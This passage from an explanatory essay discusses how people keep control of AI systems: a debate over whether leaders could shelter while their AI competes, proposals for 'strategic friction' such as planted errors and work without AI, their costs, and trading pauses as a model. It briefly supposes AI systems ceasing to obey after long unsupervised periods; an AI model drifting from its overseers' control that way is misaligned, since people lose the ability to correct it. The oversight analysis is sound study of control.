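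He still thinks coordination is likely, partly because leaders who kept control of their AI systems would have a last resort. They could shelter in bunkers while the systems competed on their behalf, then take over whatever the systems had won. This would work only if the systems still obeyed them after years without supervision, and it would not protect anyone outside the bunkers.

In his reply, Kulveit questions whether such leaders have as much control as Davidson assumes. He thinks heads of states and large companies often serve their institutions more than they control them. If a president wanted to slow down, the army, the ministries and their AI systems might all advise against it, each for sensible reasons. This describes some institutions well, but leaders sometimes overrule their advisers, and a president with his own truthful AI might find it easier to do so.

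In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a modest precedent, and it fits Davidson's picture of two leaders with a shared interest. But their statement included no inspections and did not require either side to give up an advantage it clearly wanted.

### Deliberate friction and its cost

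Even a leader who keeps the final decision may stop making real use of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention, and people who no longer do the work forget how to judge it. They propose "strategic friction", deliberate steps that make people think before or while an AI system acts, along with other ways to keep overseers alert. At the hammer company, these might include:

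- The chief executive writes down which supplier she would choose before she sees the AI system's choice.
- The system can't place an unusually large order until she has checked specific facts about it, and it offers her several options instead of one.
- The company plants known errors among the orders to see whether she catches them.
- Buyers regularly do their work without AI so that they keep their skills.

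Planted errors give the clearest information about how many of an AI's mistakes an overseer misses. If she misses three out of ten planted errors, and the system makes 20 real mistakes a year, she will probably miss about six of those. But such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the results to punish people. The researchers also want overseers who don't profit from approving the AI's work. That would be hard to arrange at the top of a company, where executives' bonuses usually depend on profit.

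The evidence for lasting harm from AI agents is still thin. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation, short experiments and programmers' accounts of their own experience. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise as they happen. That is a good reason to expect people to find it harder to adapt to agents, but it doesn't show that they will fail to.

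Friction, such as having staff sometimes work without AI, costs money, which matters if rivals avoid it. Suppose a buyer earns $300 a day and handles 100 orders a day with AI but only 20 without it. If she works without AI one day in ten, she averages 92 orders a day, and the cost of her time rises from $3.00 to $3.26 an order. On 100,000 orders a year, that costs the company about $26,000. If the company expects the AI system to fail badly once in 20 years, and buyers who had kept up their skills would then save it $1 million, the days without AI are worth $50,000 a year.

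The company should therefore pay for the practice, but its chief executive might not. If she expects to leave after four years, there is only about a 19% chance that the failure will happen before she goes. By skipping the practice, she can report higher profits every year and leave the risk to her successor. Rivals that skip it make this more tempting, because investors can see their lower costs but not their lost skills. Users may also dislike being discouraged from relying too heavily on AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to prefer systems that don't do this.

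A rule that applied to every firm would remove the rivals' advantage. The European Union's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, though a company could meet such a requirement with a person who approves everything. Kulveit and colleagues propose oversight requirements and limits on AI autonomy. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), they concede that companies might evade such measures, which might also work less well unless many countries adopted them.

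Financial markets already use pauses that apply to everyone. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. The exchange that handled the main stock index futures automatically stopped trading in them for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No trader could skip the pause to gain an advantage, because every trade in those futures went through the exchange's computers. Governments and companies don't run their AI through one central system, so they would have to agree on any pause and check that the others observed it.
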